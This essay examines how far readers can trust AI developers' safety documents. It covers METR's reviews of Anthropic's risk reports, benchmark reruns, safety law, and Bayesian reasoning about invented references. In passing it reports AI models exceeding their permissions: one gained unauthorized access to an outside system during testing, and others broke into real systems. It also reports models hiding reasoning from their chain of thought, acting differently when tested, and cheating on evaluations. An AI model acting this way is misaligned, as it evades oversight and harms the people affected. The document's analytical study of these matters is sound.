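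METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's reasoning depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that it had not trained the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, to look acceptable to people. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR wanted to compare them with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one such employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

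The most important correction came after a follow-up question. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Some of the report's safety argument relied on reading the model's reasoning, which is weaker evidence if training has taught the model to keep certain thoughts out of it. Readers of the published text could not have found this error, and Anthropic seems to have been unaware of it.

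An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on Opus 4's written reasoning and underestimated how much the model might change its behavior when it recognized a test. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Despite these problems, METR still considered the risk very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

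METR also judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them. It asked for a public summary of one redacted passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The final report discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The report doesn't include the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it.

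METR therefore took a lot on good faith, including most of the checklist answers and Anthropic's statement that it had received no relevant whistleblower reports. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR's next two reviews, in early 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In one, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

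That reassurance now looks weaker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a security test in January 2026. Anthropic's AI search had missed this incident. It happened in testing, so METR's remark about public use was still accurate. But a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if the company would have noticed one. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents for much the same reason.

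The other review covered the part of the February 2026 risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it was small, offered too few answer options and framed its questions poorly. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The survey asked only 16 people about Opus 4.6, so one answer is 6% of the total.

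With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no public reports of the model automating any important field. The conclusion was probably right, but the risk report alone did not give readers good grounds for believing it.

For both documents, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that people read the first. This is good practice because a developer could otherwise fix the faults before the review appeared, and readers would never learn how reliable the first draft had been.

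### The August 2026 risk report

METR had much less access when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

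They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The redactions mattered more this time. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its review of the draft, Claude had made a related complaint about a redacted incident. Two reviewers with access to private material therefore agreed that the public version looked more reassuring than the full one, although one of them was Anthropic's own model.

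Anthropic had announced better terms five days before this review appeared. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The company kept the right to remove confidential information.

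#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published the results of another high-access investigation on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

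The figure of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and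 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. Anthropic left out its doubts and so gave readers a firmer answer than it had. The conclusion was overconfident and the reporting somewhat selective, but there is no sign that a drafting model caused either problem.

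In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's findings may have contributed, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

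Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss. But it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have reached a different estimate.

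News coverage also left out some of METR's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It didn't mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than most research.

### METR's independence

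*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives the group. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for financial auditors. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and "tokens" (free use of their models).

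The published reviews are fairly good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. METR has exposed a wrong survey count, a mistaken answer about training and a misleading public statement. But it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low in all five reviews. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was dangerous while depending on Anthropic for access to the next one.

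An outside reviewer also needs claims that evidence could contradict. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims about risk, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does divide its argument into eight numbered claims, which helps a reviewer say exactly where the argument is weak. But one of them is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to imagine a test result that would prove this wrong.

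### Rerunning the tests

Ordinary capability scores are much easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, compared its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the scores developers had published. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
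| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of Epoch's own score, which measures how much that score would typically vary by chance. For GPT-5, this gives 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 0.55. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant, but every result was between −1 and 1. This includes the result for Llama 4 Maverick, even though Meta's launch results for Llama 4 are disputed.

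Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated a score by about 4 to 6 points without producing a statistically significant difference. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. Excluding Mistral, whose figure came from a third party, the developers' scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0. Chance could explain that difference, and it is unlikely that developers generally overstate their scores by more than about 3 points.

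This is good evidence against distrusting every number a developer publishes, but it covers only one test and one model per company, all from 2023 to 2025. Developers also know that anyone with access to a model can run GPQA, so they have a strong reason to report their scores accurately. They have less reason to be careful with a figure that nobody outside the company can check, even if the same staff produce both.

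#### The trouble with Claude Fable 5

Rerunning a test is only useful if the tester has the same model. This became difficult to ensure in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's software screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a developer's program sent a flagged prompt, the model refused it unless the developer had arranged for the older Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch.

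The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, which dropped its rank from 2nd to 94th. Both scores are correct. The lower one shows what the public product can do with biology questions. The higher one is closer to the model's ability, although Opus 4.8 supplied some of the answers.

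Other testers had similar problems. Artificial Analysis published a score for which Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required that it be allowed to keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions. These testers could not run Mythos 5 itself because Anthropic had not released it to the public, although the UK AI Security Institute did test it.

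Independent test results also need checking. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined rate of 22.0%. If all three rates cover the same set of tasks, Opus 4.8 must have taken over in about 15% of them, since 0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 ≈ 22.0. But the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. They may have counted refusals and takeovers differently, or used different sets of tasks, but a reader can't tell from the published summary.

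#### Claims about safeguards

To rerun a capability test, an outsider needs the questions, the scoring rule and access to the model. A claim about internal safeguards usually concerns events inside the company, so there may be nothing to rerun. For example, while Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms, a tester who sent dangerous requests to the public version could have found that the filters worked perfectly there without learning anything about the contractors' version.

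Past incidents raise the same problem. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic told members of Congress in August 2026 that the safeguards in its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar (2026), a US congressman who had asked for the logs, replied on September 2 that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld them. Without the logs, outsiders could test the current safeguards on similar tasks, but not on what the models actually did.

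Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later. By then, it had also finished its wider search, in which software flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. Anthropic reports finding no other cases as serious. Outsiders can't repeat that search either, so the claim depends on how well the software and Claude recognize incidents.

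### What the law requires in writing

Casar could publish his questions, but a single member of Congress cannot make a company answer them. Companies must comply with the laws on AI developers' documents, though these laws differ in what the public can see.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, this includes a detailed description of how the developer tested the model and what it found. Signatories of the code of practice also have to arrange independent outside tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for a qualified tester and can't find one. Most of the paperwork goes to the regulator. Signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

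The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and it can ask for access to source code. It is the only body discussed here that could both demand a developer's records and run its own tests without the developer's consent. But its findings may stay confidential, so ordinary readers might see the benefit only if it fines a company or orders a change.

California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure but gives the state less power to inspect. Besides the transparency report for each new model, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.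 The law does not require outside testing, but developers must disclose in the transparency report how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 also lets a developer remove trade secrets or dangerous details from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

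New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Her office said the agreed version will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

| Law | False statements | Who can inspect or enforce | Maximum fine |
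|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management | The attorney general can sue, but there is no routine inspection | $1 million per violation |
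| New York RAISE Act | Allows the state to sue over false statements | The new office oversees developers and the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California, which is less than many companies would spend on defending the case. The California law may influence developers mainly through the requirement to publish the documents and the bad publicity of a lawsuit.

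California's ban on false statements also covers only part of a system card. It applies to statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic overstated how much of its monitoring system it had red-teamed. A similar overstatement now might fall under the law because it would concern the management of such a risk, though an honest and reasonable mistake would be exempt. A wrong hallucination rate, or the wrong cheating rate in the Opus 4 card, probably would not be covered.

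### Consumer protection and securities law

General consumer law covers some of what the AI laws leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended to deceive anyone. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. A safety score with no measurement behind it would fail that test, whether an employee or a language model invented it. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

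In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law, but it can use subpoenas to get the internal records that an outside reader would need to check a claim about safeguards.

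Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The suits allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. The allegations are unproved, and they concern how OpenAI described ChatGPT in general more than any particular number in a system card. If the cases reach the stage where the parties exchange evidence, the states may be able to compare OpenAI's public statements with its test records.

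Anthropic's plan to sell shares creates another risk for the company, because US securities law lets investors sue over a materially false statement in the registration document for a share offering without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic has already repeated one safety judgment in its filing, that it has met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so it has a financial reason to get that judgment right. The law does not make Anthropic liable to investors for every error in a system card.

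### Do any of these rules cover AI drafting?

These laws make the developer responsible for the content of a safety document, however the text was produced. None of them has a specific rule on using a language model to write one. The EU can fine a company for negligence as well as for deliberate violations, so a company that sent the Commission an invented test result could face a fine even if nobody at the company knew it was false.

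Article 50 of the AI Act is the nearest thing to a disclosure rule. It requires anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes that text to inform the public about matters of public interest, to disclose the use of AI. A system card might count as such text. But the duty does not apply if people have reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Developers normally do both with their safety documents, so a model could draft most of a system card without the company having to tell readers. The exemption does not specify how thorough the review has to be, or require anyone to check the numbers against the test records.

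## How far a documentation error should lower confidence in a safety claim

Nobody has publicly confirmed an invented reference in a leading developer's system card, but a reader who found one would wonder what else in the document had gone unchecked. A safety claim in the same card, such as a refusal rate, might still be based on careful measurement. How much the error should lower the reader's confidence in that claim depends on why they believed it in the first place, and for most claims in a system card, they took the developer's word for it.

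### Believing an interested party

Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and they disagree about when it justifies a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is good reason for doubt. Most people would believe directions from a stranger they know nothing about, which fits better with non-reductionism. But they would not believe an anonymous blog without some further reason, and reductionism makes better sense of that case.

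The two views differ less over a system card. Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that listeners who can't judge a subject themselves have no automatic right to believe an expert whose interests differ from their own. An AI developer knows far more about its model than its readers do, and it benefits if they think the model is safe. This doesn't show that the developer is misleading anyone, but it means readers need some other reason to believe it.

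Interests can affect results even when everyone is sincere. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. In that comparison, 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

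Goldman also distinguishes the statements in an expert's argument that an outsider can check from those that only another expert can check. An outsider can check most of the references in a system card, but only another expert can check the refusal rate. The outsider can still use the references to judge how careful the developer was.

Other kinds of reassurance are weaker. Guerrero points out that experts can learn to sound confident. Disclosing a conflict of interest adds little if everyone already knows about it, as they do when a company assesses its own product. A track record is more useful, especially one that shows whether the expert has withheld unfavorable results or kept repeating claims after others refuted them. But such records are often patchy or hard for outsiders to interpret.

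The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for well-placed trust, not simply more trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she lists honesty, competence, reliability and motivation as the qualities to judge. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she warns that publishing more doesn't help people who receive "a flood of uncheckable information". They need to be able to trace a specific claim to its source and test it. By this standard, a 300-page system card deserves more trust than a short one only if the extra pages let readers check more. An invented reference is worrying because references are one of the few places where an outsider can test the developer's care.

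### What a long, polished report used to show

Length and polish were once better evidence of care because they took effort. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an observer can learn something from such effort. In its example, an employer can't tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but getting an amount *y* of it takes *y* in money and effort for the less productive group and *y*/2 for the other.

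Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A less productive worker would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after getting the education, so it is better to go without and earn 1.
- A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the education is worth getting.

The employer can now identify the more productive workers by their education. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

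A long report was some evidence of good test records, even for a reader who skipped most of it. A team with well-organized records could write a detailed, consistent report fairly easily, while a team with chaotic records would struggle.

If language models cut both groups' costs by 90%, the less productive worker would keep 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 and would get the education too. The employer could separate the groups again by requiring between 10 and 20 units, but for safety documents that would mean demanding even longer reports. If the models made the work cost both groups the same, no requirement would separate them, however high the cost, because Spence's signal works only when it costs the less capable group more.

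#### Evidence from scientific papers and job applications

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They collected 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024, and used software to detect AI assistance from the words in the abstracts. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

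More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, using reviewers' scores to measure merit.

The reversal doesn't show that AI assistance makes research worse. The detector misses heavily edited text, so the papers it classified as AI-assisted probably came disproportionately from people who edited less. Their carelessness could explain part of the result. The study also predates much better models, and long words are not the same as good writing. The study is still good evidence that an editor can't judge AI-assisted papers by the old rule of thumb.

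Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on the reputation of authors and their institutions. Readers of system cards could likewise rely more on the developer's name, which would benefit well-known companies whether or not their documents were more accurate.

Employers have a similar problem with job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace where a customized proposal used to be a sign of an applicant's ability. According to the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they have good reason to want a quick way to compare applicants.

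*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this didn't lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. System cards also have many standardized passages, such as descriptions of well-known tests, and a reader would learn little about the developer from how well those passages were written.

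Some signals are still riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one. For example, a developer that lets an outside group inspect its test records and publish the findings has more to lose if those records are bad. Reputation can also help. Spence's theory is about people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate signals. Leading AI developers release models every few months, so they have the opportunity and a reason to build one.

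### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief from new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much finding an invented reference should lower confidence in a safety claim. The probabilities in this example are made up.

A reader is 80% sure that people carefully checked a document. A spot check of the references finds an invented one in 2% of careful documents and 30% of careless ones. The document's main safety claim is true with probability 0.95 if the document is careful and 0.70 if it is careless. Before the spot check, the reader's confidence in the claim should be

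0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

Now imagine 1,000 documents like this one, of which 800 are careful and 200 careless. The spot check finds an invented reference in 16 of the careful documents and 60 of the careless ones. A document that fails the check therefore has a 16 in 76 chance of being careful, or about 21%. The reader's confidence in the safety claim falls to

0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.70 ≈ 0.75.

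The claim is still probably true, but the chance that it is false has risen from 10% to 25%. That could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to use the model in a hospital.

If the spot check finds nothing, confidence in the claim rises only to about 91%. Passing is weak evidence of care because 140 of the 200 careless documents also pass. One invented reference can lower trust in a developer much more than a clean list can raise it.

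#### If separate teams handle the references and the tests

The example assumes that the same habits affect both the references and the safety tests. If separate teams handled them, and one team's care was unrelated to the other's, an invented reference would be no evidence about the tests, and confidence in the claim would stay at 90%. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the same habits affect both, confidence falls to about 83%, halfway between 75% and 90%.

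Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have been just as likely to agree had the claim been false. Similarly, an invented reference counts against a safety claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is false. In the original example, the spot check finds an invented reference in about 19% of documents with a false claim and 6% of those with a true one. With entirely separate teams, it finds one in 7.6% of documents, whether the claim is true or false.

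| Situation | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The same habits affect references and tests | 90% | 75% |
| There is a 50% chance that they do | 90% | 83% |
| Entirely separate teams | 90% | 90% |
| Outsiders have repeated the test | 94% | 91% |
| A reference checker raises a flag that nobody has confirmed | 90% | 89% |

In the fourth row, the claim is assumed to have a 90% chance of being true even if the document is careless, because outsiders got a similar result. Ordinary capability scores are closer to this case, since Epoch AI has been able to compare them with its own. In the last row, the checker is assumed to wrongly flag at least one real reference in 45% of documents, the rate calculated earlier for a single check of 40 real works. A reader should therefore confirm that a reference is invented before drawing any conclusion about the rest of the document.

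A real company is unlikely to separate testing completely from writing the background sections. Different teams may do the two jobs, but they often share a deadline, and someone has to combine their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a United Nations commission whose report on population trends included a sentence comparing North, Central and South America. Some members knew about North America and others about Central or South America, but none knew that the comparison was true until the report came out. A system card could likewise contain a conclusion that no single person had checked.

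An invented reference in technical documentation suggests a problem in the writing or final review, where someone could also have miscopied a score. It is weaker evidence that the testers ran the test badly. A reader who finds one should therefore first ask whether the reported scores match the test records.

### "It was only a footnote"

A bad footnote isn't direct evidence about a measurement, though a developer might go further and argue that it is irrelevant to the measurement. Deloitte made a similar argument when it maintained that its faulty references did not affect its findings. If the reader can inspect the test records, those are much better evidence than the footnote, and a good set of records should outweigh it.

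Without the records, the reader has to rely on signs of the developer's care, so the footnote matters more. As in a research paper, an invented source would do more damage if cited as proof that the test measures what it is supposed to than if cited in a paragraph on the history of AI.

The objection is also a reason not to count the same mistake several times. Five invented references might all come from one chatbot answer that someone pasted in without checking. The first would show the lack of checking, and the other four would add much less. If the five were in chapters by different teams, they would be stronger evidence of a problem with the company's review process.

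### Developers that publish their corrections

A reader who lowers their trust after every known error may penalize developers for disclosing their mistakes. Suppose one developer makes 10 errors in a document, then finds and publicly corrects eight of them. Another makes 20 and corrects one. The first has published eight times as many corrections, but its document has two errors left and the other's has 19.

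The number of corrections is a poor measure of accuracy because it also depends on how hard a company looks for errors and whether it admits them.

By O'Neill's separate standards of honesty and competence, a correction is evidence of honesty, but it also shows that the original checks missed something. A reader might reasonably think better of the developer's honesty and slightly worse of its competence. O'Neill also distinguishes honest mistakes from deception, which she considers the real threat to trust. Hiding a known error would be much closer to deception, and one such case should lower a reader's trust more than several prompt corrections.

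Easy corrections are weak evidence of honesty, because a developer could fix dozens of spelling mistakes to look open while ignoring a misleading safety claim. A correction that makes the company's product look worse is better evidence, since a dishonest company would have more reason to avoid it. Anthropic's correction of the cheating rate in the Opus 4 card is an example.

The worked example can treat a developer's own correction as different evidence from an error that an outsider finds. The reader would need to estimate how often careful and careless developers publish such corrections. If careful developers do so more often, because they keep looking for errors after publication, a correction should make the reader more confident that the developer is careful.

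### Errors in documents written by people

A reader who expected perfection would also have to reject a large part of the scientific literature that people wrote without AI.

How far an error should lower confidence depends on how much more common it is in careless documents than in careful ones. Suppose a spot check finds a wrong page number in 20% of careful documents and 30% of careless ones. Finding one would lower confidence in the safety claim only from 90% to about 88%. An invented reference had a much larger effect in the earlier example because it was 15 times as common in careless documents. A careful author can easily mistype a page number, but one who opens every cited work will notice if a work doesn't exist.

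An invented reference is weaker evidence of fraud than it was before ChatGPT, because an honest author can now publish one by failing to check a model's output. But it is still good evidence that nobody checked that part of the document.

The same reasoning applies to text that a person wrote without AI. If an employee copies a score from the wrong row, the reader has as much reason for concern as if a model had done it. Knowing that a model drafted the text mainly helps the reader decide which errors to look for.

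### Whether trust has fallen

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust even when nobody has found an error. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann examined how people react when someone admits using AI for a task. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (*Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025).

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even among people who used AI often and knew it well.

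These experiments are good evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust, but they don't show that the reduction is deserved. A professor who used AI might have graded more accurately than one who didn't. The experiments also compared people who had learned about AI use with people who hadn't, so they don't measure a fall in trust over time.

Staying silent is risky too. In another University of Arizona article, Schilke and Reimann write that trust appears to fall further if others later expose the use of AI. If disclosure reduced trust by 18% and exposure reduced it by 30% (a made-up figure), staying silent would lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 60%. A company that had a model draft its system card might expect a much lower chance, since readers can't reliably identify AI drafting from the finished text. The loss of trust from disclosure therefore gives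 developers a reason not to disclose AI drafting unless a rule requires it.

How a developer discloses AI use may change how much the disclosure reduces trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some disclosures did not reduce trust and that the level of detail mattered. It describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. Readers of a system card might react differently, particularly if the disclosure explained how people had checked the numbers. Schilke and Reimann think it is unclear whether the trust penalty will last as AI use becomes more common.

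The idea that AI drafting has eroded trust in developers' safety documents therefore rests on related cases. The studies described here measured reactions to teachers, advertisements, designers and news articles, and none tested readers of system cards. They make some loss of trust plausible but can't show whether it has happened or how large it is.

A survey of attitudes would answer only part of the question. O'Neill argues that people often tell pollsters they distrust an institution while continuing to rely on it. Their behavior is better evidence, provided they have a real alternative. For safety documents, researchers could look at whether companies that buy AI models have started running more of their own safety tests, or asking for outside reviews before signing a contract. Sales would be much weaker evidence, because few customers seem to choose a model by its documentation.
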